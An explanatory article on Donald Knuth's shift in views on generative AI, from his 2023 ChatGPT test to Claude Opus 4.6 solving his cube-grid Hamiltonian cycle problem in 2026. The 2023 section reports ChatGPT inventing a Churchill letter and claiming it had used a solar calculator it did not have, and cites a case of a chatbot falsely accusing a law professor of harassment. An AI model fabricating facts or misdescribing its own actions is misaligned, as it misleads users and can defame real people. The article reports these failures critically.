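# Donald Knuth's change of mind about generative AI after Claude Opus 4.6 solved his problem

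## Who Donald Knuth is and what happened in 2026

The American computer scientist Donald Knuth reported in *Claude's Cycles*, a short note dated 28 February 2026, that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a mathematical problem he had been working on for several weeks. The AI company Anthropic had released the model about three weeks before the note. Knuth opened the note with "Shock! Shock!" and went on to write, "I'll have to revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days". He was 88 and had been writing a reference work on algorithms since 1962.

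The problem concerns routes through a cubic grid of m × m × m points. Three one-way arrows leave each point, and each arrow raises one of the point's three coordinates by 1 (a coordinate already at its highest value goes back to 0). Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing all the arrows among three closed routes, each of which visits every point exactly once. He had solved the case m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had then found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, which made it very likely that solutions exist for all larger m but didn't provide a general rule. Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own wording, and about an hour later he had a short program that gave correct answers for the odd values he tried. Knuth proved that it works for every odd m from 3 upwards. The even values were still unsolved when he dated the note, and other people, working with other models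 as well, solved them within days.

Knuth had posed the question shortly before, in the answer to an exercise for a book he was drafting.

### Knuth and his books

Bezroukov writes in *Portraits of Open Source Pioneers* that Knuth was born on 10 January 1938 in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, where his father taught in a Lutheran school. According to the career summary in Mansour's *Interview with Don Knuth* (2021), he earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1963, joined Stanford University as a professor in 1968 and received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1974, at the age of 36. He received the National Medal of Science in 1979 and the Kyoto Prize in 1996. Since 1993 his title at Stanford has been Professor Emeritus of The Art of Computer Programming, which is also the title of his main work. He also wrote TeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians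 and computer scientists use to prepare most of their papers.

*The Art of Computer Programming*, or TAOCP, is a multi-volume work on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which computers sort, search and calculate. At the end of 1999, *American Scientist* named it one of the twelve best physical-science monographs of the century, alongside Einstein on relativity and Dirac on quantum mechanics. Knuth responds with "Wow!" on his web page for the books, *The Art of Computer Programming (TAOCP)*.

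The project began in the early 1960s, when the publisher Addison-Wesley invited Knuth to write one book about compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. He drafted 3,000 pages by hand before someone at the publisher told him how long a book that would make, according to a 2006 *Stanford Magazine* article that the TeX Users Group (TUG) has reproduced. The book became a plan for seven volumes, three of which came out between 1968 and 1973.

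Much of his time since has gone into Volume 4, on combinatorial algorithms, which are methods for finding arrangements that satisfy given conditions among a vast number of possibilities. The subject has grown so much that the volume now comes in parts. Part 4A (883 pages) appeared in 2011 and 4B (714 pages) at the end of 2022, but only the first third of 4C is out so far, as a paperback from early 2025. It has nearly 500 exercises with detailed answers, and Knuth (2026), in *Recent News*, adds that some of the answers have answers. He also lost years to TeX. His web page lists Volume 5 as "in preparation", although hiblick (2026), in *Donald Knuth, Near The End*, writes that Knuth has yet to start on it. After Volume 5, he means to revise the first three volumes and condense all five into a single book. Volume 7 is to cover compilers, the subject he started with, but he promises it only "God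 willing" and only if nobody else has said what he wants to say by then.

The grid problem comes from a draft chapter in this unfinished part, on Hamiltonian paths and cycles (a Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route that visits every point once), which Knuth intends for Volume 4C. So when he called Claude's solution impressive, he was judging a result in the field he knows best. He claimed less expertise in LLMs, writing at the end of the note that he looked forward to returning to stories he was "much more qualified to write than stories about LLMs".

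### Letters, batches and hexadecimal dollars

Knuth gave up his email address on 1 January 1990, after some fifteen years of using email. He explains in *Email (let's drop the hyphen)* that email is fine for people who need to be on top of things, but "my role is to be on the bottom of things". He wants long stretches of uninterrupted study. Questions have to come by post, a secretary picks out the urgent ones, and he deals with the rest in batches, about one day every six months. Emails sent to the wrong address become scratch paper for printing test pages.

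These habits shaped the events of February 2026. Stappers ran the session with Claude and sent Knuth the result, so Knuth's change of mind that month did not come from long use of a chatbot. Similarly, a graduate student had typed Knuth's questions into ChatGPT for him in 2023. Knuth ended the revised note by asking readers not to write to him about it. The president of TUG passed this request on to the group's members in a column that calls Knuth the first among the great teachers of the TeX world.

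Knuth accepts email only for reports of errors, and he pays for them. According to *Books in Print by Donald E. Knuth*, the first person to report a genuine mistake in one of his books is entitled to at least $2.56. The amount is a programmer's joke. Programmers often count in base 16 (hexadecimal), where 256 is written as 100, so *Frequently Asked Questions* calls 256 pennies "one hexadecimal dollar". A significant suggestion earns 0.20 hexadecimal dollars, or 32 cents.

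For almost forty years Knuth paid by personal cheque, but few recipients cashed them. Now I Know's *The $2.56 Trophy* quotes his count from 2008, when people had cashed nine of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the start of 2006. Others displayed theirs with his account number visible. He stopped sending cheques that year. *Knuth stops writing checks* (2008) reproduces his announcement, in which he blamed a flaw in the way banks transfer funds electronically and said he had recently had to close three accounts after criminal attacks on them. Winners now receive a certificate of deposit from the Bank of San Serriffe, which he wrote has branches in Blefuscu and Elbonia. All three places are fictional, and San Serriffe is an island state that the *Guardian* invented for April Fools' Day in 1977.

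Finding a new mistake in Knuth's books used to be hard work. *My Knuth reward check* (2011) is a reader's account of spending part of a holiday on the search. The first candidate was the reader's own confusion, the second was already on Knuth's list of known errors, and the third, on page 574, won the reward. Knuth insists on checking every report himself, which he could do when finding a mistake took that much effort. By November 2026, readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and he declared a moratorium.

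### What a language model is, and what changed after 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, in reply to a request. It calculates the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, based on the request and what it has written so far. It then picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model. Training adjusts these numbers, first so that the model predicts existing text well and later so that it gives more useful answers.

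"Generative AI" is a wider term for AI systems that produce text, images or code, unlike a spam filter, which only sorts messages. Knuth puts the phrase in quotation marks. He does the same with "AI" by itself, for instance when he says on his news page that "AI" can explain a riddle about his 88th birthday. The riddle involves Japanese friends, Brazilian tapioca pancakes and a piano with four more keys than the usual 88. *Beiju* is both the Japanese name for an 88th birthday and a Brazilian name for the pancake.

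When Knuth tried ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, it had been available for about four months. The version he tried answered from its training alone and could neither look anything up nor run a calculation to check itself. In the record Knuth (2023) put online, ChatGPT was asked where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July, and it gave coordinates and named the city of Kagoshima. Kagoshima lies well north of the tropics, so the sun is never directly overhead there. Asked why it had given that answer, ChatGPT said it had entered the date and place into a solar calculator, which it did not have. Its English was excellent throughout. Knuth noted that GPT-4, which already existed, reportedly did better than the system his student could use.

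Claude Opus 4.6 is also an LLM that produces text piece by piece, but Knuth calls it a "hybrid reasoning model", meaning that it can either answer at once or first write out its working at length, trying ideas and dropping them. With access to a computer, it can also write a program, run it and use the output to choose its next step. Running programs mattered a great deal for the grid problem, because a program can check whether a proposed route visits all the points by following the arrows and counting. A plausible but wrong idea therefore usually failed within the session, before any human had to read it. Claude made 31 numbered attempts, which it called explorations, and many failed in this way. Stappers had to restart it several times and remind it to keep its notes up to date.

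### The dates

- **7 April 2023.** Knuth has a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT and sends his comments on the answers to the scientist Stephen Wolfram.
- **Early February 2026.** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6.
- **27 February 2026.** News of Claude's solution reaches Knuth.
- **28 February 2026.** Knuth dates the note.
- **3 March 2026.** The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes its opening paragraph, and the note begins to circulate widely.
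- **6 March 2026.** Date of a revised version, in which Knuth adds a computer-checked proof of the odd case and solutions of the even case.
- **25 November 2026.** Cut-off date of the moratorium that Knuth (2026), in *Moratorium*, announces: he will not look at later error reports until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question.
- **3 December 2026.** Knuth gives his annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, under the title "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming".

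Knuth dated his note 28 February 2026, so the "yesterday" in his statement is 27 February. People often date the statement to March because Willison (2026) posted the paragraph under the heading "3rd March 2026", where Knuth's opening words about what he "learned yesterday" naturally suggest 2 March. Five days later, Daring Fireball's *Donald Knuth on Claude Opus Solving a Computer Science Problem* (2026) brought the same lines to another large readership, crediting Willison. The revised note also carries a March date next to the original one, but the paragraph can't come from that revision, made on 6 March, because Willison had quoted it three days earlier.

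### The evidence

The sources for this episode differ in what they can establish. Knuth's 2023 test was a single run of twenty questions that he never meant as a study. The test and the letters around it are informal, and they are better evidence of his opinion at the time than of what the models could do. The session with Claude is known mainly through Knuth's retelling, which quotes at length from the model's log. It gives the order of events, but one successful run doesn't show how often the same model would succeed again. The correctness of the construction is the most secure part of the story, because Knuth published a proof and Kim Morrison rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof doesn't settle how to divide the credit between Stappers and the model. The evidence for Knuth's change of mind is his note and his conduct over the rest of the year,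 including the notices on his website and the December lecture. Stanford University's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026) describes AI tools as "unreliable a year ago" and now "amazingly helpful", but it is an announcement and doesn't record what Knuth said in the lecture. Faisal (2026) reports in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* that the recording went private after the livestream, so for now the content of the lecture is known from press reports and accounts by people such as hiblick. These need checking against Knuth's own pages where possible. For example, Faisal places a dispute between Knuth and Wolfram over a GPT-written program in 2022, while the exchange about ChatGPT that Knuth published dates from April 2023, and it is unclear whether that is a second exchange or a wrong date.

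## What Knuth said about language models before 2026

Knuth wrote in 2026 that he would have to revise his opinions about "generative AI". The fullest published version of those opinions was then a letter he had sent in April 2023 to Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and entrepreneur behind the mathematical software Mathematica, about twenty questions he had put to ChatGPT. Knuth admired ChatGPT's prose, distrusted its facts and decided to leave the subject to other people. He had already explained his distrust in a 2021 interview, before ChatGPT existed.

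### The 2021 interview

Lex Fridman interviewed Knuth in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Donald Knuth*. Fridman described GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant based on an OpenAI language model. A programmer types the first line of a function and a comment about its purpose, and Copilot suggests the rest. Fridman said the code was often very good, though not provably right. Knuth asked, "But how do you know whether it did a good job or not?" Fridman could only point to the many examples where it had.

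Knuth then recalled a colleague at the California Institute of Technology in the 1960s, an inspiring speaker who thought it didn't matter whether computers got the right answer as long as people were happy with it. Knuth feared that computing was going the same way, with people accepting more and more because "this seems to work". In a conflict of interests, he said, neither side would understand why a machine had made its decision, and the problem would grow over five or ten years as each system built on the previous one. When Fridman suggested that Knuth was on the side of correctness, Knuth replied that he was "on the side of understanding".

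Knuth said such systems would be marvellous if they improved medical diagnosis or helped guide a scientific experiment. But he worried about uses that seriously affect people's lives, and gave the example of a program for a "slaughter bot". When Fridman asked whether the human mind is more than a computation, Knuth declined to take a side. He didn't want people to believe something just because he had said it.

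Knuth had some firsthand experience with machine learning. In 1957, as a student, he wrote a tic-tac-toe program for the IBM 650, a computer with room for only 20,000 decimal digits. The program kept one digit for each board position, from 0 for bad to 9 for good. After each game it raised the digits of the winner's positions and lowered the loser's. Two players that started out moving at random took about 600 games to reach play that always ended in a draw. Knuth said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the program had learned only how to avoid losing, probably because of how he had designed the rewards. He could look up what it had learned about any position, which nobody can do as directly with the billions of numbers in an LLM.

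### The test of 7 April 2023

Knuth (2023) thought of his twenty questions while cycling home from Stanford. He wrote all of them before seeing any answers, so he couldn't steer the conversation towards a success or a failure. A graduate student entered them into ChatGPT, and Knuth sent Wolfram the complete answers with a comment on each. When he later put the letter online, he edited only his own comments.

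Knuth said he wanted to see what form the answers would take and didn't really want to know the answers themselves. He chose most of the questions to test different skills. Several contain a trap, such as a request for a poem that can't exist or a question about a market on a day when it's closed.

Knuth's question about the sun came from one his father asked in 1968. His father was about to travel to Japan and wanted a photograph of himself without any shadow, so he asked ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program, where and when the sun would be directly overhead. It replied, "Why do you ask?" He was very disappointed, but he did get his photograph.

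Knuth gave no marks. His comments sort the answers roughly into six that he praised, seven about which he had mixed feelings and seven that were wrong:

| No. | Question or task | Knuth's comment | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Knuth says to Wolfram about ChatGPT | Hard to fault, except that it understates his role in TeX | Praised |
| 4 | Who wrote Beethoven's 10th Symphony | "Excellent", but misses three things easy to find online | Praised |
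| 7 | "Why did you say that?" (after the answer about the sun) | Understood "you" and "that" with "flying colors", but repetitive | Praised |
| 8 | Whether Donald Trump eats betel nuts | "Bravo" | Praised |
| 14 | A sentence with bad grammar in three places | "Bravo" for overcoming "its own censors" | Praised |
| 15 | A recipe with blueberries, granola and wonton skin | Great understanding of recipes as a genre | Praised |
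| 2 | What Wolfram says to Knuth about ChatGPT | Very unlike answer 1, and omits Wolfram's physics and Mathematica | Mixed |
| 5 | What an "optimystic" is | Pretty good, but should have guessed an optimistic mystic | Mixed |
| 9 | Themes in the ballet from the musical *Flower Drum Song* | Missed that he meant musical themes, but beautifully organised | Mixed |
| 11 | A sonnet that is also a haiku | Neither one, but most lines scan and "sonnet-haiku" is "brilliant" | Mixed |
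| 12 | A sentence of five-letter words only | Five words out of eight, better than most people manage | Mixed |
| 17 | A question in the dancing-men cipher from Sherlock Holmes | Weak and meaningless, but made the connection with ciphers | Mixed |
| 19 | The most beautiful algorithm | "Marvelous rhetoric", with one "dumb" suggestion | Mixed |
| 3 | Why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1] | "Fouled up beautifully" | Wrong |
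| 6 | Where and when the sun is overhead in Japan on 4 July | Couldn't check it himself; a correspondent found it wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | How many chapters *The Haj* has | "Almost totally wrong" | Wrong |
| 13 | An essay without the word "the" | First paragraph fine, the others "unforgivably" disobey | Wrong |
| 16 | What Churchill thought of Alan Turing | Apparently well done, "yet fake" | Wrong |
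| 18 | Whether the NASDAQ will rise on Saturday | "Bad" | Wrong |
| 20 | The ugliest algorithm | "Surface-only understanding of buzzwords" | Wrong |

Some of these answers could be grouped differently, since the Beethoven answer has gaps and the essay begins well. Answer 7 is the oddest of the praised answers, because in it ChatGPT describes a solar calculator that it had never used. Knuth was testing whether the program could tell what "you" and "that" referred to, and it could. He didn't comment on the invented calculator.

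Knuth also could not check the answer about the sun, because he no longer remembered enough physics. His correspondent Peter Weigel did the calculation for him and found that, even in late June, a one-metre stick would cast a shadow of about 14 centimetres at noon in Kagoshima, the city ChatGPT had named.

### Four wrong answers

The question about Binomial[-1,-1] was a joke at Wolfram's expense, and it needs a little mathematics. A binomial coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so C(4, 2) = 6. Mathematicians extend the definition to negative numbers by keeping the rules that hold for positive ones, but at C(−1, −1) two of the rules conflict. The first is the addition rule of Pascal's triangle:

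C(n, k) = C(n − 1, k − 1) + C(n − 1, k)

With n = k = 0, the left side is 1. On the right, C(−1, 0) is 1, because by the usual convention there is exactly one way to choose nothing, so C(−1, −1) must be 0. The second rule is symmetry, C(n, k) = C(n, n − k), which makes C(−1, −1) equal to C(−1, 0), or 1. Mathematica returns 1, but Knuth insists on 0, which he says has been the correct value for more than fifty years.

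ChatGPT answered that the value is undefined and that Mathematica wrongly returns 0. Knuth wished Mathematica did return 0, since that is the value he wants. ChatGPT also made mistakes in its working. It gave the usual formula, n! / (k! (n − k)!), but left out the factor k! when it put in the numbers. It arrived at 1/0, although the remaining denominator was 0!, which equals 1. Knuth wrote, "But it's all expressed in marvelous English prose".

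ChatGPT's answer about *The Haj*, a 1984 novel by Leon Uris, at first looked to Knuth like the best one yet. It described a book with 51 chapters and an epilogue, divided into three titled parts whose chapter counts added up to 51. According to Knuth, the novel has a prelude, 77 chapters and no epilogue, and its parts have quite different titles. He was amazed by how much credibility the confident tone gave to "made-up nonsense".

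Knuth's correction also contains a small mistake. He writes that the book has four parts, then lists five, with 20, 16, 10, 17 and 14 chapters. These add up to 77, so "four" is just a slip, which a careful reader can catch from the list. The numbers in ChatGPT's version agreed with one another, so only someone with the book could tell that they were wrong.

When asked what Churchill thought of Turing, the mathematician who helped to break German codes in the Second World War, ChatGPT described a 1941 letter to the War Cabinet in which Churchill supposedly called the work at Bletchley Park "the secret weapon that will win the war". Knuth believed the letter to be a total fabrication. The well-documented letter from that year is one that Turing and three colleagues sent to Churchill in October, a month after Churchill had met Turing on a visit. Knuth did agree with ChatGPT that there's no evidence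 of what Churchill thought of Turing personally.

Such inventions could do harm. Knuth had just read in the *Washington Post* that ChatGPT had accused a law professor of sexual harassment on a class trip to Alaska, citing a 2018 *Post* article. The trip never took place and the article didn't exist. "How does one train an AI to make up such convincing lies?" he asked Wolfram. This takes no special training, because a model that learns to produce likely text will produce a likely-looking quotation or reference whether or not a real one exists.

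ChatGPT didn't invent anything in its NASDAQ answer, but it missed that the question was about a Saturday, when the NASDAQ doesn't trade. It gave a general answer about share prices, saying that many factors affect them, that it couldn't predict them and that investors should consult an adviser. This would have been sensible for a weekday. Knuth saw a similar problem in the answer about ugly algorithms, which discussed methods "for finding prime numbers" without distinguishing between two tasks. The Sieve of Eratosthenes lists all the primes up to some limit, while the Miller–Rabin test examines a single number. ChatGPT recommended both as improvements on the same slow method, and Knuth asked which of the two tasks the answer referred to.

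### "Emphatically not for me"

Despite all this, Knuth began his comments by calling ChatGPT's answers "extremely impressive responses, sometimes astonishingly so", and he understood why Wolfram and others were paying attention. He rated the wordsmithing above 99% of the copy that people write. He also thought ChatGPT was clearly doing more than continuing a text in the most predictable way. His one complaint about the style was that it still hyphenated words that copy editors had stopped hyphenating decades ago.

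Near the end, he worried about what would happen when many people used a machine that wrote well but had little knowledge. He recommended a column in the April issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, had "brilliantly" described the "terrifying consequences" of these developments. He added that novelists had written for decades about the world after a "singularity", when superintelligent machines exist, but as far as he knew, none had foreseen the period before it, in which machines are perhaps 0.01% intelligent and millions of people can use them at almost no cost. The percentage is a rough indication, not a measurement, of how far he thought ChatGPT was from real intelligence.

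Knuth granted that working out "how to fake it" raises plenty of interesting problems, but wrote that he would leave that research to others and devote his time to "developing concepts that are authentic and trustworthy". In a postscript, he asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients, because he had already spent far too much time on ChatGPT. He called the topic timely and too important to ignore completely, "but it's emphatically not for me".

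In the postscript, that last phrase is about how an 85-year-old with several volumes still to write would spend his days, though out of context it can look like a verdict on AI. Five weeks earlier, Knuth had said something similar about quantum computing, another fashionable subject. Laussy recalls in *Donald Knuth* that he asked him about it at an online question session on 1 March 2023. Knuth replied that having "computation" in its name didn't make the subject accessible to him. He said he would keep trying but wouldn't give it a lot of time, which doesn't imply that he thought quantum computers were fakes.

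Knuth went further than that in one part of the letter. After the line about authentic and trustworthy concepts, he told Wolfram, "I hope you do the same", so he was also advising a friend to stay away. His choice of adjectives implies that he found ChatGPT's output neither authentic nor trustworthy, which was a judgement about the technology that could change as the technology improved.

### One run, and what GPT-4 did with the same questions

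The test was a weak measure of what language models could do, even in 2023. Knuth ran it only once, and the answers to the first two questions were "dramatically different" even though he had deliberately made the questions almost identical. A second run of all twenty might well have moved several answers from one group to another. Knuth was also the only judge, and he caught mistakes where he knew the subject or could check the facts. Many of the tasks were word games, and none required a new mathematical result. The test is therefore little evidence of how even that version of ChatGPT would have handled a problem like the one Claude solved in 2026.

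Knuth's test also used the weaker model, and within weeks he saw what a difference GPT-4 could make. In early May 2023 he asked Wolfram a question about the Wolfram Language, the programming language of Mathematica, in which 16^^2b means the hexadecimal number 2b, or 43 in decimal. Knuth wanted a function that would use the ^^ notation to convert the text "2b" to that number. He added, "maybe I should have asked chatGPT".

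Wolfram replied with a built-in command, FromDigits, which gives the right number but doesn't use the ^^ notation. Later that day he gave Knuth's question, word for word, to GPT-4. It produced one line:

`foo[x_String] := ToExpression["16^^" <> x]`

This attaches the characters 16^^ to the front of the text and has the system evaluate the result, which is what Knuth had asked for. In a postscript to the published letter, Knuth called it "the best possible answer" and marvelled that GPT-4 had identified the language he meant, though he hadn't named it. He allowed that Wolfram might be playing games with him. He also quoted Wolfram's setting for the model, "Temperature 0.7", with the comment "whatever that means" (it controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word). So when the letter went online, it already ended with a success, on a programming question whose answer Knuth could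 judge at a glance.

Jessime (2023), in *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4*, put all twenty of Knuth's questions to GPT-4 in May. It was essentially right on three of the seven questions that had previously been answered wrongly. GPT-4 recognised that the sun can't be directly overhead in Japan on 4 July, mentioned that the NASDAQ doesn't normally trade at weekends, and wrote an essay without "the". It also explained "optimystic" as a blend of "optimist" and "mystic", which was the guess Knuth had missed.

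GPT-4's other answers were less impressive. It gave *The Haj* eight chapters, which is even further from 77 than the first answer. Its sentence of five-letter words was "Every night Henry reads about magic spells", but "spells" has six letters. It still took the question about *Flower Drum Song* to be about a ballet of that name. It stated that no detailed personal remarks by Churchill about Turing are on record, but two paragraphs later it claimed Churchill had said that Turing made the single biggest contribution to the Allied victory.

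GPT-4 partly succeeded on the binomial question. It correctly reported that Mathematica returns 1, but justified that value by letting both arguments approach −1 independently, which gives no single limit. The limit is 1 if the arguments move together and 0 if the second reaches −1 first, so the calculation can yield Mathematica's value or Knuth's. Readers need some mathematics to spot this mistake, and GPT-4's wording again gives no sign of it.

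Jessime's rerun was also a single run, and Knuth didn't comment on it. But it has one advantage over any rerun with a recent model. GPT-4's output gave September 2021 as the end of its training data, long before Knuth posted his questions and corrections. The training data of recent models may include both, so a correct answer about the chapters of *The Haj* could come from his letter.

### Wolfram's program, the spiders and the months before the note

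The GPT-written program that Knuth and Wolfram argued about was for MMIX, the model computer that Knuth designed for *The Art of Computer Programming*, so he was an unusually good judge of it. Faisal dates the argument to 2022, which is doubtful because ChatGPT was available for only about a month of that year, although Wolfram could have used an earlier GPT model. Faisal also says that in the lecture of 3 December 2026, Knuth displayed a printout of the reprimand he had given Wolfram for sending him the program to debug.

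The year may instead be 2023, because in his letter from that year Knuth refers to computer code that Wolfram had shown him the day before, which could be the MMIX program. The tone doesn't quite fit a dressing-down, however. The letter is friendly throughout, and Knuth mentions the code as an example of the kinds of writing that ChatGPT understands well, although his closing advice and request to drop the subject might pass for a mild rebuke. The spring of 2023 still seems the likelier date, because the two men were certainly exchanging letters about ChatGPT then. But Knuth doesn't mention MMIX in the letter, and there may have been a separate exchange.

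Claude first turns up in connection with a much older program. In 2001 Knuth and Frank Ruskey wrote a paper on what they called "spider squishing", and Knuth put a program called SPIDERS online to go with it. The task is to list every possible selection from a set of items when choosing one item can oblige you to choose others as well. Knuth's solution uses coroutines, which are routines that can pause and later continue where they left off, and he regarded the program as an especially instructive example. On his news page, Knuth writes that his Korean friend Soojin Nam has found a serious bug in it "with the help of Claude". Nam also told him how to fix it, and Knuth believes that the program now works correctly "at last". (He adds that he is against squishing actual spiders.)

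Knuth gives no date for this item. It appears well below the news of 2026, between an item about the February 2025 paperback and one about a project that began in the spring of 2024. He doesn't keep the page in strict order, so 2024 or 2025 is only the most likely date. If that's right, Knuth already knew before the note that Claude had helped someone find a mistake in his program SPIDERS that had gone unnoticed for more than twenty years. He evidently didn't count this as a great surprise, because the same page announces the note under the heading "'AI' greatly surprised me for the first time".

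There is less evidence from the last months before the note. Turing Minds, a series of talks by Turing Award winners, lists Knuth among its 2025 speakers but doesn't summarise what he said. Stanford University's announcement of the 2026 lecture describes AI tools as still unreliable a year earlier, which would mean late 2025. According to Faisal, Knuth told the audience that, like most people, he felt the world shifting under his feet in December 2025. If he remembered this correctly, his opinion had begun to change about two months before Claude solved his problem. But he was speaking a year later, and it's easy to date a change of mind too early once everyone else has changed theirs.

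His views just before the news would be more telling. According to his calendar, he was due to be in San Francisco from 18 to 22 February 2026 for the Gathering for Gardner, a meeting for fans of the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, and to hold a session there called "All Questions Answered". Any answer he gave about AI at that session came less than ten days before he learned what Claude had done.

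## The record of Claude's session: how the construction was found

Knuth recounts the session from the log Claude kept as it worked, and adds what Stappers told him about the parts that went badly.

### The problem

For any whole number m above 2, the directed graph has m³ vertices, each labeled ijk, with three coordinates between 0 and m − 1. Three arcs leave every vertex. One raises i by 1, another raises j and the third raises k, modulo m, so a coordinate of m − 1 goes back to 0. For m = 3 there are 27 vertices and 81 arcs, and the arcs from 021 lead to 121, 001 and 022. Knuth asked for a general way to divide all 3m³ arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles. Each cycle needs m³ arcs to visit every vertex, so the three cycles use all of them.

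The obvious attempt gives the first cycle every arc that raises i, the second every arc that raises j and the third every arc that raises k. This uses each arc once, but a route that only raises i returns to its start after m steps. For m = 3, the first set therefore forms nine separate loops of three vertices instead of one loop of 27. Joining the loops of all three sets at once is hard because any arc that one set gains has to come from another.

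Mathematicians had worked on similar problems for decades, and *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (Park, 2026) lists what they had settled. Curran and Witte had shown that graphs of this kind always have at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Keating had worked out when the two-dimensional version splits into two such cycles. Splitting the three-dimensional version into three cycles was still an open problem.

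Knuth cites a 1982 paper in which Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved that m = 2 is impossible. Knuth himself had solved only m = 3, and Stappers had found a separate solution by computer for each m from 4 to 16. The solution for m = 16 is a list of choices at 4,096 vertices, and it doesn't help with m = 17 unless someone can find a pattern in it.

### The first fourteen explorations

Claude began by restating the problem as a choice of one of six permutations at every vertex, because there are six ways to assign the three arcs at a vertex to the three cycles. Any such choice uses each arc exactly once, so Claude only had to check that each of the three routes is a single loop. The blog post *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026) gives the number of possible choices as 6 to the power m³, which is about 10²¹ for m = 3 and about 10⁹⁷ for m = 5.

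Claude first considered only the three permutations that rotate the order of the cycles, so a single number (0, 1 or 2) would specify the permutation at each vertex. It tried linear and simple quadratic formulas for that number, but none worked. The rule it eventually found uses five of the six permutations, including two that aren't rotations, so no formula of this type could have produced it.

In its second exploration, Claude tried a brute-force search for m = 3, fixing the permutation at one vertex at a time and backtracking whenever it reached a contradiction. Claude abandoned the search as too slow.

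In the third exploration, Claude tried a two-dimensional version of the problem, an m × m grid with two arcs from each vertex. It found a walk it called a "serpentine", which takes the first direction m − 1 times and then the second direction once, and does this m times in all. For m = 3, the walk visits all nine vertices and the unused arcs form a second Hamiltonian cycle, which solves the two-dimensional version. Knuth found this step "really impressive". Claude had recognised the grid as a Cayley digraph, a type of graph built from a group in algebra, and had written the pattern for general m, although for some reason only m = 3 appeared in the log.

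The fourth exploration extended the serpentine to three dimensions. The walk covers one level of the cube, then moves up to the next and starts again. Knuth corrects a slip in the formula Claude gave and identifies the walk as the classical modular m-ary Gray code, which is on page 299 of his own Volume 4A. The walk is a Hamiltonian cycle, but removing it leaves each vertex with only two arcs, so a choice at one vertex forces choices at others. Claude described the remainder as having a "rigid structure making decomposition difficult". In the fifth exploration it found some cycles there, but they didn't lead to a solution.

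Knuth describes the next nine approaches only briefly. In one, Claude looked at the vertices where i + j + k is one less than a multiple of m. None of the nine led to anything promising.

### Layers and random search

In exploration 15, Claude grouped the vertices by s = (i + j + k) mod m, an idea that the final rule depends on. This grouping divides the graph into m layers of m² vertices each, which Claude called "fibers." Every arc raises one coordinate by 1, so it also raises s by 1 modulo m and leads to the next layer, with the last layer leading back to layer 0.

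This makes the problem much smaller. A route returns to layer 0 every m steps, so it is a single loop through the whole graph exactly when it visits every vertex of layer 0 before repeating one. For m = 101, that leaves 10,201 vertices to track instead of more than a million. Park bases a whole proof on the same observation, and so does *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* (2026), which GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a week after Claude's session.

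Within a layer, i and j determine k, so Claude could now treat each layer as a flat grid. It first tried giving every vertex in a layer the same permutation and rotating that permutation from one layer to the next, but this failed. Random search found solutions for m = 3, but Claude saw no pattern in them.

By exploration 18, Claude had turned the layers into a working program, and an exhaustive search solved m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Claude had abandoned this case in exploration 2 because the search was too slow. In the new solution, all the vertices of layer 0 had the same permutation. In exploration 20, Claude saw the same feature in a solution for m = 4 found by simulated annealing, a search that repeatedly makes small random changes to an arrangement. It accepts improvements and, early on, some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck.

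Claude returned to the serpentine in exploration 21. Combining one fixed permutation in layer 0 with a version of the serpentine in all the other layers looked promising, but only when m was odd. This was the first sign in Knuth's account that odd and even values of m might behave differently.

Claude then ran simulated annealing (SA) on a larger scale. In exploration 24 it reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalise them. After exploration 25 it correctly concluded, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math." Stappers had been in much the same position before the session, with solutions for many values of m and no general rule, though Claude now also had the division into layers.

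### From a near miss to a program

For a while Claude moved away from the layers. It suggested in the log that it should stop thinking in fibers and "think directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle". This nearly worked in exploration 27. Claude took the three-dimensional serpentine as the first cycle and made the other two by swapping the roles of the coordinates. All three were Hamiltonian cycles for every m from 3 to 9, but at 3(m − 1) vertices, two cycles needed the same arc. For m = 9 this happened at just 24 of the 729 vertices, all of them in the last layer.

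The handful of conflicts was harder to repair than it looked. In exploration 29, Claude proved that many plausible repairs were impossible, and wrote that this "kills" the approach of rotating one cycle and correcting a single layer. The three coordinates would have to have different roles.

In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20. In that solution, the permutation depended only on j in layer 0 and only on i in layers 1 and 2. Knuth doesn't give the value of m, but it was probably 3, since a solution for m = 4 would also have a layer 3.

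In exploration 31, Claude turned this into a Python program for general m, which gave correct decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 about an hour after the session began. The rule came from a pattern in a solution that random search had produced eleven explorations earlier. Claude had dismissed random search as a way to find a general construction, and it was right that annealing couldn't supply one by itself.

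### The rule, and one cycle by hand

Knuth simplified Claude's program and rewrote it in the language C. At each vertex, the program works out s, looks at i or j, and picks one of six lines of instructions:

| Layer | Condition | First cycle raises | Second cycle raises | Third cycle raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
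| 0 < s < m − 1 | any other i | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |

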